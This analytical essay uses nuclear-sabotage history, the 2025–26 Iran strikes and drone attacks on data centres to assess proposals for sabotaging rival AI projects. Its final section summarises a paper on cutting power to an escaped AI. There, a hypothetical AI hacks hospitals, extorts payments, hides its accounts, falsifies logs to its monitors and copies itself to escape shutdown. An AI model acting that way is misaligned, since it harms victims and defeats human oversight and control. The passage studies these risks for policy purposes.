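Stuxnet, the worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, is the usual model for covert sabotage of an AI project. Most experts believe the United States and Israel built the worm. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) reported in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* that Iran took about 1,000 centrifuges out of service and replaced them in late 2009 or early 2010.

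Stuxnet may have broken some of Iran's centrifuges. The evidence was that more had broken than usual during a long spell of poor performance, but they often broke without sabotage. Such frequent failures help a saboteur, because the owner may blame bad parts or careless staff. Sabotage of a large AI training run might be similarly hard to recognise, since hardware faults are common there too.

Within months, Iran had replaced the centrifuges that Stuxnet damaged at its Natanz enrichment plant, and its stock of low-enriched uranium kept growing through 2010. Stuxnet may still have slowed the plant's expansion or made Iranian engineers distrust their equipment. After security researchers published their analysis of the software, Iran also knew what to look for.

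The political scientist Jon Lindsay argued in 2013 that Stuxnet gave a strong state a marginal extra advantage over a weaker one. Building such a weapon was complicated enough, he thought, that attack was harder and defence more feasible than people supposed. He also argued that cyberattacks were most attractive when deterrence was working, presumably because states that fear open war look for something milder. These conclusions were nearly the opposite of the common view that cyberattacks help weak states, favour the attacker and undermine deterrence because nobody knows who is responsible.

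This last point fits the United States and China well, because both have good reason to avoid a war with each other. The point about strong and weak states does not fit them, because China could put far more effort into defending a leading AI project than Iran could into defending Natanz. Lindsay also wrote long before AI systems could hack at the level of a nation-state. These systems may have made weapons like Stuxnet much easier to build, though defenders can also use them to find their own weaknesses.

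MAIM's supporters want sabotage to deter rival AI projects as well as delay them. Stuxnet is poor evidence that sabotage deters, since Iran continued to enrich uranium after discovering the attack.

### Syria, where nothing followed

On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a reactor that Syria was secretly building with North Korean help near Deir ez-Zor, in the east of the country. Syria did not rebuild it or retaliate, which makes this about the best result for an attacker among the recorded cases.

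Syria did not retaliate, although it was better able to than Iraq because it borders Israel and had missiles and chemical weapons. *The Begin Doctrine*, a 2018 essay published by the Israeli research institute INSS, attributes Syria's restraint to Israel's silence, which gave the Syrian president, Bashar al-Assad, "room for denial" and meant he did not have to respond. Israel had also planned to stay quiet about its 1981 raid on Osirak, but its prime minister, Menachem Begin, announced it, apparently because an election was coming.

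Amos Yadlin, who wrote the essay, is not a neutral judge, since he was one of the pilots in 1981 and headed Israeli military intelligence in 2007. But his explanation is plausible, and it suggests how an attack might be deniable and still send a clear message, which is seldom possible. Assad could surely work out who had bombed his reactor, but Israel's silence spared him from having to say so in public. A government that found a rival's malware in its data centres might also prefer the rival to stay silent. Keeping the matter quiet would be harder if the victim were a private company with worried customers and staff who talk to journalists.

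Syria had also concealed its reactor from international inspectors, so a loud complaint would have drawn attention to its own conduct. Iraq could present itself as the injured party because it had bought Osirak openly and under inspection. AI projects are more like Osirak in this respect, because companies build data centres openly.

The reason Syria did not start again is less clear. The civil war that began in 2011 would have made rebuilding almost impossible, but Syria apparently did not try in the more than three years between the attack and the war. It may have lacked the expertise. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, an October 2011 policy brief by Braut-Hegghammer, suggests that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the victim's nuclear programme is. A state with very little nuclear infrastructure may find the cost of starting again too high. A state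 that has mastered the whole process can rebuild faster, and its engineers and officials have an interest in doing so. Attacks on states between these two stages have mixed results.

In 2016, Braut-Hegghammer argued in *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* that dictators who run weak states through personal rule tend to lack the administrative ability to manage a nuclear weapons programme, and that Assad would probably fail if he tried again.

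These explanations fit Syria but do less to distinguish it from Iraq, which was also a personal dictatorship. The CIA called Iraq's nuclear programme rudimentary before the raid, yet Iraq went on to spend billions. Saddam's motives and the public humiliation of the raid may have mattered more than Iraq's technical level, but two cases are too few to tell.

### What larger samples show

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps collected every instance between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons. They then tested statistically what made a state more likely to do so.

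The main influence was how threatened the attacker felt. States were more likely to attack when they thought the other country might use nuclear weapons or otherwise behave aggressively. Fuhrmann and Kreps found no good evidence for the popular ideas that fear of military retaliation or of international condemnation holds states back. A history of violent conflict between two states made an attack or a serious plan for one more likely. Other researchers reran this part of the analysis in 2020 and got the same number, which confirms the calculation but doesn't show that the result would hold under different assumptions.

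If the finding applied to AI, it would support the MAIM paper's forecast that a frightened state will act despite the risks. But the data combine attacks with serious plans for attacks, so a government that drew up a plan and then abandoned it for fear of war would still count as a case. The results are also little help in predicting how fear of nuclear retaliation would affect a decision to bomb a Chinese or American data centre, because none of the targets had nuclear weapons.

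The same two researchers then studied whether attacks work, using 16 cases from 1942 to 2007. They separated peacetime strikes from raids during a war between the two countries, such as those of the Iran–Iraq war. The peacetime strikes delayed the target's programme modestly. The wartime raids were less effective, even though a country already at war has less to lose by attacking repeatedly. Often the attackers missed or did not know where the important sites were.

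They also found that the attacks that caused delays came well before the target was close to a bomb, when an attack is hardest to justify. Yadlin describes the same dilemma from the attacker's side. A reactor is easy to destroy early on, when the world sees no good reason to do it, but by the time the reason is obvious, the reactor is running and can't be bombed safely. For AI, this supports Abecassis's suggestion to draw the line at chips and data centres, long before an intelligence recursion, and his worry that few people would accept an attack at that point.

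### The attack on China that never came

In the case most like a contest between today's great powers, nobody attacked. In 1963 and 1964 American officials considered destroying China's nuclear programme before its first test. President Kennedy was alarmed enough to have his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, find out whether the Soviet Union would help or at least stand aside. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was not interested.

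A State Department study in 1964 advised against attacking China's nuclear sites, arguing that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power enough to justify it. American intelligence might have missed important sites, and China could rebuild, so an attack would only have delayed the programme while doing the United States serious political harm. On 15 September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than make an unprovoked attack alone. They left open the possibility of striking the sites if war with China broke out for another reason. China exploded its first bomb a month later.

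The doubts about intelligence were justified. American analysts had expected China's first bomb to use plutonium, but the bomb used enriched uranium. A strike aimed mainly at plutonium production might have missed the material for the bomb and still started a war.

The United States then lived with a nuclear-armed China, and an American president visited Beijing within eight years. This is some evidence that governments overestimate the danger of a rival catching up, and perhaps of one getting ahead. But Johnson's advisers were judging a weapon that the United States already had in large numbers. Their reasoning would be much less reassuring to a government that expected a rival's superintelligence to leave it defenceless.

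### Where the comparison misleads

Braut-Hegghammer counts only three clear cases of limited attacks on nuclear infrastructure: Osirak, the Syrian strike, and the 1942 and 1943 sabotage of a plant in occupied Norway that supplied the German programme. Larger samples also include wartime raids or attacks that never happened. Attackers choose targets they expect to hit, so the record probably makes attacks look more effective than they would be against a typical programme, let alone a well-defended one.

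None of the countries attacked had nuclear weapons. Iraq had little ability to strike Israel in 1981, and China had not yet tested a bomb when the United States considered attacking its programme in 1964. North Korea could do terrible damage to South Korea even without nuclear weapons, and when a strike on it was discussed, the American general Gary Luck warned that "they will be coming south." The mild response to the Osirak and Syrian strikes is therefore weak evidence about how China or the United States would respond.

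A nuclear programme also depends on materials and equipment that are hard to replace, and sometimes on a foreign supplier that can refuse to replace them, as France did. A developer whose trained model is damaged can restore a stored copy. Chips are more like reactor parts, because few factories can make the best ones. An attacker whose allies control the supply of chips could turn a few months of damage into a longer delay. This might add little delay for China, since the United States already restricts Chinese access to advanced chips. American companies would probably get replacements as fast as the factories could make them.

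France would have needed one to three years to rebuild Osirak, a modest delay given that Iraq took a decade to get near a bomb. The same delay would matter much more if superintelligence were two years away, so the case for partially sabotaging an AI project would be stronger than the nuclear record suggests.

Whether an attack would make the victim try harder depends on how hard it was already trying. Iraq in 1981 could increase its effort a great deal. The leading American AI companies have much less room to do so, because they already spend nearly everything they can raise, and an attack might affect their security more than their speed. China has more room if Rendall and colleagues are right that it is not yet determined to race to superintelligence. If so, the attack on Osirak is a better guide to how China would respond than to how the American companies would.

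Sabotaging an AI project would probably also make it harder for outsiders to see what the project is doing. According to the Belfer Center brief, an attack can drive a nuclear programme underground and give outsiders a false sense of security. Iraq hid its programme even with inspectors in the country. No international inspectors monitor AI projects today, so outsiders rely heavily on what companies choose to publish and sell. A government whose leading laboratory had just been sabotaged could stop much of this publication and sale within days.

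Iraq and Syria each depended on a single above-ground reactor. Berenji (2025), in *Why Israel's security doctrine won't help it achieve strategic stability*, notes that Iran had spread its nuclear sites across the country, buried many of them deeply and trained its own experts. Iran's programme was therefore more like a large AI programme than theirs were, though Iran too had no nuclear weapons when Israel and the United States attacked it in 2025.

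## Iran after the strikes of June 2025

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites and destroyed much of the programme without ending it. Eight months later they went to war with Iran again. In November 2026 that war was still unresolved, and international inspectors did not know where Iran's most highly enriched uranium was.

### Twelve days in June

Enriching uranium raises its share of the isotope uranium-235. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to about 3–5%, and weapons-grade uranium is about 90%. Iran had reached 60%. Stephen N R explains in *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb* that going from 60% to 90% takes much less work than going from natural uranium to 60%. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries use nuclear material peacefully, estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of 60% uranium on 13 June 2025.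 That would be enough for about ten bombs if enriched further.

On 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement. The same day, Iran declared a new enrichment plant, its fourth, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the plant on 13 June, but had to cancel because Israel began bombing that day.

The United States struck three sites on 22 June, and Israel's attacks continued until 24 June. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating, two at Natanz and one at Fordow. The attacks also affected four plants at Isfahan that processed uranium or made fuel, and an unfinished reactor at Khondab. Thirteen of Iran's 22 declared nuclear facilities were unaffected, but most of these were small reactors, laboratories or parts of the Bushehr power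 station.

Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel throughout the campaign. On 23 June, after giving warning, it also fired missiles at an American air base in Qatar. The attack on the base killed nobody, and a ceasefire followed the next day.

Much of Iran's uranium enriched to 60% was in a tunnel complex at Isfahan. The attackers destroyed the machines that had enriched it, but according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*, the IAEA and Western governments still believed in February 2026 that most of the uranium was intact.

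### What the inspectors lost

The IAEA stopped inspecting when the bombing began and withdrew its staff by the end of June. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Inspectors returned to Bushehr in late August, and on 9 September Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspecting every declared site. Iran formally ended the Cairo agreement on 20 November, after the IAEA's board passed a resolution demanding information about Iran's uranium. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* cites the agency's finding that Iran had taken no steps to implement the agreement.

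Iran still allowed some inspections. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (27 February 2026) records at least one visit to every undamaged facility except a power plant in the early stages of construction, which held no nuclear material. Iran refused access only to the bombed sites and the new Isfahan plant, but those sites mattered most. Satellite images showed regular traffic around the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels and activity at Natanz and Fordow. The agency could not determine the purpose of this activity.

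The United States and Israel attacked again the next day, and Iran's partial cooperation largely ended. In June, the IAEA reported in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) that it could not verify the size, composition or location of Iran's enriched uranium, how many centrifuges Iran had, or whether enrichment had stopped. The agency has inspected only Bushehr since the second war began.

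Before the 2025 strikes, inspectors had verified 432.9 of Iran's 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. IAEA guidelines call for checking such material every month, but by November 2026 the agency had not done so for 17 months. The 440.9-kilogram figure is therefore an estimate of what Iran had on the day the bombing started, though press reports sometimes give it as the current stock.

The agency knows even less about the Isfahan enrichment plant. Iran said in February 2026 that the plant had been attacked, but did not say where it was or whether it had contained uranium. The IAEA offered to start by examining the design at an office in Tehran, and Iran did not agree to that either. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that diplomats think the plant is in the same tunnel complex as much of the 60% uranium. If they are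 right, Iran may have both the material and a place to enrich it further behind the same entrances. But no inspector has ever seen the plant, so it could also be an empty hall.

### The second war

The United States and Iran were still negotiating when the war began on 28 February 2026. They had held talks in Geneva two days earlier and were due to start technical discussions in Vienna the following week. Trump announced aims ranging from destroying Iran's ballistic missiles to ensuring that it could never have a nuclear weapon (Sullivan, 2026, *Has Trump achieved his goals in the war with Iran?*). The war killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

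The new attacks damaged the entrance buildings of a Natanz enrichment plant and severely damaged a heavy-water plant at Khondab. They also hit a structure about 350 metres from the reactor at Bushehr. The IAEA made no major changes to its assessment after three months of war, according to The Algemeiner's *First IAEA Report on Iran's Nuclear Program Since February Shows Little Change* (2026). That may mean the attacks achieved little against the nuclear programme, but it may also reflect how little the agency could see.

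Iran retaliated much more widely than it had in 2025. It took control of shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, a vital route for oil and gas, while the United States blockaded Iranian ports. The Associated Press's *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026) describes an Iranian drone attack that heavily damaged a passenger terminal at Kuwait's main airport and killed one person. Other Iranian drones struck Amazon data centres in the Gulf. Fuel prices rose around the world.

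A ceasefire began in April and the two sides reached a preliminary peace deal in June, but fighting resumed on 8 July. At the end of August, Associated Press' *After six months of war in Iran* (2026) found no prospect of an end to the war. In November, Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) judged that the US midterm elections had made a new full-scale attack less likely for the time being. Late that month, Trump said a deal was still possible, but that if the United States struck again, it would target Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex near Natanz, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pickaxe Mountain will be target if US strikes Iran again*.

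### What Iran has threatened

Iranian politicians have talked about going further than Iran did before the strikes. On 15 November 2026 Mohammad Javad Larijani, a former senior judiciary official and adviser to the supreme leader, said that Iran might enrich uranium to 90% for propulsion systems, but that this would not necessarily mean building a bomb. Stephen N R notes that his remarks were not an official decision.

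Iran has moved somewhat further towards leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster, reported a withdrawal bill in September. NEWSru.co.il's *Парламент Ирана готов в экстренном порядке принять закон о выходе из договора* (2026) reported that on 23 November the chairman of the parliament's national security committee said members were ready to pass a withdrawal law urgently. Parliament had not yet passed one, so the treaty still bound Iran.

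These threats are weak evidence that Iran has decided to build a bomb. A government that wanted one might do better to stay in the treaty and say nothing, as Iraq did after the bombing of Osirak. Threatening to leave also gives Iran something to trade in negotiations. But leaving would remove the legal basis for inspections, so the United States might treat even a bargaining move as a reason to attack.

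On 16 November, Iran's Deputy Foreign Minister Kazem Gharibabadi said IAEA inspectors could not enter the damaged sites until the war had permanently ended and Iran's conditions had been met. He suggested that requests for access might be attempts to find out how well American weapons had worked. In Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), Iran's envoy to the agency argues that blaming Iran for the loss of monitoring confuses cause and effect.

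Gharibabadi's suspicion is self-serving but has some basis. An inspector's account of what survived at Fordow would help anyone planning another strike, and the United States sits on the IAEA board, which receives the agency's reports. The United States, Britain, France and Germany reply that no technical obstacle prevents inspections and that the agency's staff have long been ready to return. Iran is also obliged to report on the sites, and the IAEA says that feeling threatened does not entitle Iran to suspend that obligation.

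### Did the strikes work?

The case that the strikes set back Iran's nuclear programme rests mainly on the destruction of its enrichment plants. Iran would need time, money and skilled people to replace them, and would have to do so under threat of further bombing. The Pentagon said in July 2025 that the strikes had set the programme back by one to two years, although a leaked early assessment by its own intelligence agency had put the delay at only a few months. Iranian officials later said that the country was no longer enriching uranium. As of November 2026, there was no verified evidence that Iran had used the absence of inspectors to move towards a bomb.

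On this view, the strikes were worth the loss of inspections. A country with hidden uranium and no working enrichment plant is further from a bomb than one with uranium under inspection and three working plants. If Iran had decided to build a bomb in June 2025, inspectors could have raised the alarm but not stopped it.

Others think the strikes left Iran with a programme that outsiders can no longer monitor. The surviving uranium has already been through most of the enrichment needed for a bomb, so Iran might be able to finish the job in a much smaller plant than those it lost. If so, the loss of "most enrichment capacity" is a misleading measure of the damage, because Iran would need only a small part of its former capacity to make a few bombs.

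Outsiders could see less before the attack than that argument may imply. In February 2021 Iran stopped giving IAEA inspectors access to undeclared locations and to the workshops that made and assembled centrifuges, so there might already have been centrifuges the agency didn't know about. The day before the bombing, the IAEA's board also concluded that the agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material. The strikes ended the regular checking of Iran's declared uranium, which was the most valuable part of the monitoring that remained.

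The loss of monitoring can also make a second attack more likely, even if the victim does nothing. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that Iran has a secret enrichment plant. If inspectors would find such a plant 90% of the time and they find nothing, the chance falls to about 2%. If the government has only spies and satellites, which would find it 30% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance only to about 15%. A government willing to attack at anything above 10% would attack only in the second case. These numbers are invented, but Iran cannot easily prove that it has no secret plant while it keeps inspectors out.

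### Evidence that would decide it

The most useful evidence would be a count of the 60% enriched uranium. If inspectors found nearly all of it in the Isfahan tunnels, the strikes would look much more successful, because Iran would have left its best material unused for 17 months. If a substantial amount were missing, Iran could have moved it to a secret site.

Inspectors would also need to see the new Isfahan plant and find out when Iran had installed any equipment there. If the plant was ready before June 2025, the attackers had missed an important target. Equipment installed later would be evidence that Iran was rebuilding. From the ruins at Natanz and Fordow, inspectors could estimate roughly how many centrifuges the bombing had destroyed, but not how many Iran still had elsewhere, because of the gap in monitoring since 2021.

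Iran's intentions would be harder to establish. Decades after the raid on Osirak, historians learned from Iraqi sources how it had changed Saddam Hussein's nuclear plans. Similar records from Tehran could show whether the strikes persuaded Iranian leaders that they needed a bomb or that trying to build one was too dangerous. Even then, nobody could be certain what those leaders would have done if Israel had not attacked.

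### How far 2025 explains 2026

The partial success of the 2025 strikes gave the United States and Israel a reason to attack again. The United States wanted Iran to give up its uranium enriched to 60%, and that demand would have mattered much less if the strikes had destroyed the material or if inspectors had accounted for it. The first campaign may also have encouraged the second, because Iran's attack on the base in Qatar had killed nobody and American leaders could have concluded that Iran would hold back again.

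But the war had other causes. In January 2026 Iranian security forces violently suppressed mass protests, and the United States then began its largest military build-up in the region since the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Iran's missiles were among the stated reasons for the war, and the killing of the supreme leader is hard to explain as an attempt to finish destroying Iran's centrifuges. These disputes would have remained even if the 2025 campaign had destroyed all of Iran's enriched uranium.

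The timing also suggests that the missing uranium alone did not force the attackers to act. Inspectors had recently regained access to the undamaged sites, and more talks were days away. The uranium had been missing for eight months, and there is no public evidence that Iran was about to turn it into a bomb. The unfinished strikes were probably a substantial cause of the 2026 war, but not a sufficient one. A successful campaign might have made war less likely without preventing it, and the two sides were already so hostile that they might have gone to war in 2026 even if nobody had bombed Iran in 2025.

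### What the comparison means for MAIM

In September 2025, between the two wars, Hendrycks and Khoja published their defence of MAIM, in which they called it analogous to "the ongoing US preemption of Iran's nuclear-development efforts". They used the comparison to explain how MAIM differs from nuclear retaliation, and did not claim that the strikes had succeeded. But by choosing this example, they invited readers to judge MAIM partly by what happened next in Iran.

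Some of what happened supports MAIM. Two states twice attacked a programme they feared, as its forecast would suggest. They also wrecked large industrial sites that Iran had spent years building and protecting. But Iran, like the targets of earlier attacks, had no nuclear weapons, so the case is little evidence of what either government would risk against China.

Iran's case is less encouraging about where sabotage leads. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that pressure will bring reluctant states to accept transparency and verification. Iran did agree to inspection procedures in Cairo and negotiate in Geneva, and pressure may have helped bring this about. But it never let inspectors into the bombed sites, and it gave the threat of attack as its reason, telling the IAEA that removing the threat would create the conditions for further cooperation.

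This also weakens the argument that a rival's defiance after limited attacks reveals its intentions. A state hiding a bomb programme would keep inspectors out of its damaged sites, but so might a state that only feared another air raid. If both would do so, the attacker learns little from the refusal. It may still treat the refusal as proof of a bomb programme and attack again.

Stored copies of an AI model, like the uranium at Isfahan, can survive the destruction of the site that produced them. But uranium keeps its value, whereas a model that was the best in the world in June 2025 would be far behind by November 2026. A developer that lost its data centres but kept its models would therefore fall behind quickly unless it could find other computers to continue its work.

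After the first campaign against Iran, the two sides went eight months without a major war. In that time, negotiators reached an inspection agreement that Iran never carried out and held talks that the next attack interrupted. A government that bombed its rival's data centres to gain time for talks would have to negotiate under similar conditions.

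## Attacks on data centres and attempts to cut their power

On 1 March 2026, the day after the second war with Iran began, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Another landed near a third Amazon site, in Bahrain, and damaged it. Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reports that these were probably the first deliberate air strikes on data centres.

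Iran was retaliating during a war, and the sites provided cloud services to banks, delivery companies and other ordinary customers. There is no sign that Iran was trying to stop anyone from training a frontier AI model. The strikes are still the clearest public evidence of what happens when someone bombs a large computing site.

### What the drones damaged

The strikes damaged the buildings and cut off power to the equipment. In some places the fire suppression systems then caused water damage. For the first 24 hours Amazon said only that "objects" had caused "sparks and fire", according to EnterpriseAM, a business news site that had itself gone offline.

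Amazon Web Services (AWS) divides each of its cloud regions into at least three zones, each with its own power and cooling so that the others can keep running if one fails. The UAE region lost two of its three zones and the Bahrain region lost one. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* points out that the design allows for the loss of a single zone but not for a coordinated attack on several. Three large UAE banks, two payment firms and Careem, a ride-hailing and delivery company, reported disruption.

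Many customers recovered much sooner than the buildings did. AWS urged them to move their work to regions in the United States, Europe or Asia. Careem and the payment firms were working again within days. EnterpriseAM got its site back by moving it to another AWS region and restoring missing data by hand from its own copies.

On 30 April, two months after the strikes, AWS said the UAE region still could not reliably support customers' applications, although some ran normally. Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026) found 37 services in the UAE still listed as disrupted. According to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026), the company had also suspended billing in the region.

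### Threats and responses

Iran's Fars news agency said Iran had targeted the Bahrain site to learn how such centres supported enemy military and intelligence work. AWS declined to comment on the claim. The American military runs some of its work on AWS, including Anthropic's AI model Claude, but it is not publicly known whether the strikes affected any military computing. An Air Force contractor quoted by Tom's Hardware said the more sensitive government work stays in facilities inside the United States.

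Drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region again later in March. That month, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, counted 29 technology facilities in four countries on Iran's target list, as Small Wars Journal (2026) reports. Around the start of April, channels linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard named 18 companies as targets. The Express Tribune (2026) lists Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and the Abu Dhabi AI firm G42 among them.

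Iran then threatened Stargate UAE, a campus being built in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI and its partners at an estimated cost of $30 billion. This was the closest it came to threatening a frontier AI project. According to w.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE* (2026), Iran said it would hit the campus if the United States attacked Iranian power plants. It was using the threat to deter those attacks, and its demand had nothing to do with what OpenAI might train there. Iran may also have been bluffing, since it had not hit the site in a month of fighting.

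The UAE prepared air defences around the campus, according to Ynetnews' *Iran targets OpenAI's $30B UAE data center, threatens 'total destruction' in warning*. The Middle East Institute expected the Gulf states to continue with their AI plans, because they still had the same reasons for wanting to depend less on oil. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy for the Biden administration, suggested that companies building in the region might need missile defence. The American government was already bombing Iran, so it is hard to identify a separate response to the attacks on Amazon.

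The Gulf response looks more like hardening than backing down. But Iran had not asked anyone to stop building AI, so the response is poor evidence of what a government would do if halting its AI project would end the attacks.

### From cloud services to a training run

The strikes support Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that big data centres are exposed. In *Iran's revenge*, Chan (2026) cites Mike Chapple, an IT professor, who says such sites are too large to hide easily. Chan also notes that their guards and fences are meant to keep out intruders, not missiles. The data centres also rely on cooling and power equipment outside the server halls. In Bahrain, a near miss put a zone out of action.

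Such damage would not necessarily stop a well-funded AI project. AWS lost most of one of its 39 regions and part of another. A developer with several large sites could move work from a damaged site to the others.

A training run might be harder to move than a bank's app, though. The app needs a modest number of servers, which any region can supply, while training a frontier model can take a huge number of the best chips working together, and few places have that many to spare. So the same strike could delay a frontier project more than it delayed Careem, even if the developer kept a copy of its model.

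The case is an even weaker guide to how nuclear powers would behave. Iran had no nuclear weapons. It was already under heavy attack and had less to lose by striking than China would have if it bombed a data centre in Virginia in peacetime. It is also impossible to infer from an ongoing war how the United States would respond to such an attack.

Iran answered an attack on its territory by hitting an American company's property in two neighbouring countries. If a state sabotages a rival's AI project, the rival might likewise retaliate against data centres in allied countries, where defences may be weaker. People with no part in the dispute could then lose access to their bank accounts. Building data centres in remote places, as MAIM's supporters advise, would reduce deaths but not prevent this kind of harm.

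### Pulling the plug at home

In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University paper, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude that American officials could not lawfully cut the power to an escaped AI quickly, even though a government acting on its own soil need not get past air defences or risk a war. They identify five ways an order to cut the power could fail. These include difficulty finding the computers running the AI, backup power at the site, and uncertainty about which institutions have the legal authority to act.

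Cutting the power is the last of six steps in the paper's escalation ladder, because it is the least precise and the most costly.

| Step | Who would act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect and monitor | Developer or the firm using the AI | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| Voluntarily disconnect it and revoke its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | The AI has accounts that nobody knows about |
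| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on computers the developer doesn't control |
| Shut down the building | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| Force network companies to disconnect it | Internet carriers and exchanges | One missed connection is a problem, and the legal powers are untested or unsuitable |
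| Cut off grid power | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the AI uses computers abroad |

Colgan and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented case. A medium-sized firm adapts a licensed model for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented computers. Over several weeks the AI breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. It creates new accounts for itself and gives the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The original developer has no control over the adapted version.

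Colgan and colleagues deliberately chose a moderately dangerous system, because officials might ignore the legal obstacles if civilisation were at stake. In a lesser emergency, officials would probably have to go to court, which Colgan and colleagues consider the realistic route if private firms won't act. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that American electricity law makes no provision for suddenly disconnecting an industrial site because of something its computers are doing to people thousands of miles away. By the time a court had ruled, the AI might have copied itself elsewhere.

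The earlier steps could also fail together. A developer might refuse to act for commercial reasons, or people might disagree about whether control had been lost. A capable AI could encourage both the refusal and the disagreement by deceiving or persuading the people in charge. A slow or incomplete shutdown would then warn the AI and give it time to move.

Colgan and colleagues accept that cutting the power is unlikely to work against an AI that can move faster than officials can find it and issue an order. The paper also deals with a harder target than most sabotage proposals, because running a model takes much less computing than training one and can happen at smaller, more numerous and less visible sites. The American government could find a giant training campus much more easily, and could order its owner to stop. The paper is therefore weak evidence that the government could not halt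 an American training run, but good evidence that it might fail to stop a finished model that had spread.

### Backup power in Virginia

The paper refers to two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Such switches to backup power are well documented in Northern Virginia, the leading US region for data centres.

On 10 July 2024 an equipment fault on the grid led 60 data centres in northern Virginia to switch to their own generators simultaneously. They had been using about 1,500 megawatts, more than a typical nuclear reactor produces. Data Center Dynamics reports that the grid operator, PJM, and the local utility, Dominion, had to cut the output of power stations quickly to avoid widespread blackouts.

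A larger switch followed on 22 July 2026, when a transmission line failed at 7:56 in the morning. Wharton (2026) reports in *Dominion Load Transfer Event* that about 3,800 megawatts moved to backup power, the most PJM has ever experienced. The data centres left the grid in two waves. PJM explains that the first departures raised the grid's voltage, which led more sites to disconnect.

In both cases the data centres disconnected themselves in response to a disturbance, not a deliberate attempt to turn them off. A deliberate cut would last longer, and backup generators eventually need more fuel. But Gottlieb, citing the state's environmental regulator, reports in *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES* that data centres used backup power for several days after a substation fire in Loudoun County in the summer of 2025. Several days might be plenty of time for an AI to copy itself, though not for a developer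 to finish a long training run.

A government could stop fuel deliveries or send police into the building, but it would need to know which building to target and have the authority to act. Colgan and colleagues describe both problems, among others. Cutting power to many large sites at once, in case the AI was in any of them, could also destabilise the grid for everyone else, as nearly happened in 2024.

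Some of the rules now under discussion would not help. PJM has proposed that in grid emergencies it could order large users that haven't brought their own power supply to reduce their use or switch to backup generators (Spotlight PA, 2026). This would clarify the authority to take a data centre off the grid, but the plan is meant to save electricity and lets the computers keep running. Savalia (2026), in *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, expects mandatory rules to make data centres stay connected through brief disturbances, which would protect the grid but leave the generators in place.

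Some new sites will hardly depend on the grid. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) cites a count of 12 projects, with about 10.6 gigawatts of announced capacity, whose developers plan to use on-site power as the main supply. In July 2026 a smaller off-grid data centre in Virginia lost its gas turbines for 24 hours and ran on diesel generators instead.

A government that orders a power cut, even in its own territory, would therefore probably stop only some of the computers. Others would keep running on backup power, and officials might not know whether the AI was still running on them. A foreign saboteur could ignore American electricity law but would face the same backup generators, and could not use courts or police to shut down the remaining computers.

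### Chinese accounts and American critics

A rival could also try to slow the construction of data centres by encouraging local people to oppose them. In 2026 some American politicians and allies of the technology industry accused China of doing this. If the accusation is true, this would be among the least escalatory forms of sabotage.

In June OpenAI reported that it had disrupted two covert networks linked to China that had used ChatGPT to create content meant to influence American debates about tariffs and AI's energy use. Later that year, the social network X said it had identified 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts involved in influence operations. About 200 of them had posted about American AI and energy policy in ways that could manipulate the debate. According to Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage*, their posts included complaints about electricity prices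 and cartoons of data centre operators getting rich at the public's expense. X's owner, Elon Musk, also has AI businesses that need data centres, so X is not a disinterested source.

The evidence that these operations changed anything is much weaker. OpenAI reported that the campaigns it found had failed to catch on. Samm Sacks, a technology scholar interviewed in *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026), thinks Chinese state media usually exploits arguments that Americans are already having. Other experts considered it far-fetched that China was driving the backlash to any meaningful degree.

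Americans also have many reasons of their own to object to data centres, and two hundred accounts could hardly explain the extent of the opposition. In a University of Pennsylvania survey in early August, 61% opposed new data centres in their area, 12 percentage points more than in February and March. Real residents fill council meetings, and officials of both parties have increasingly backed moratoriums.

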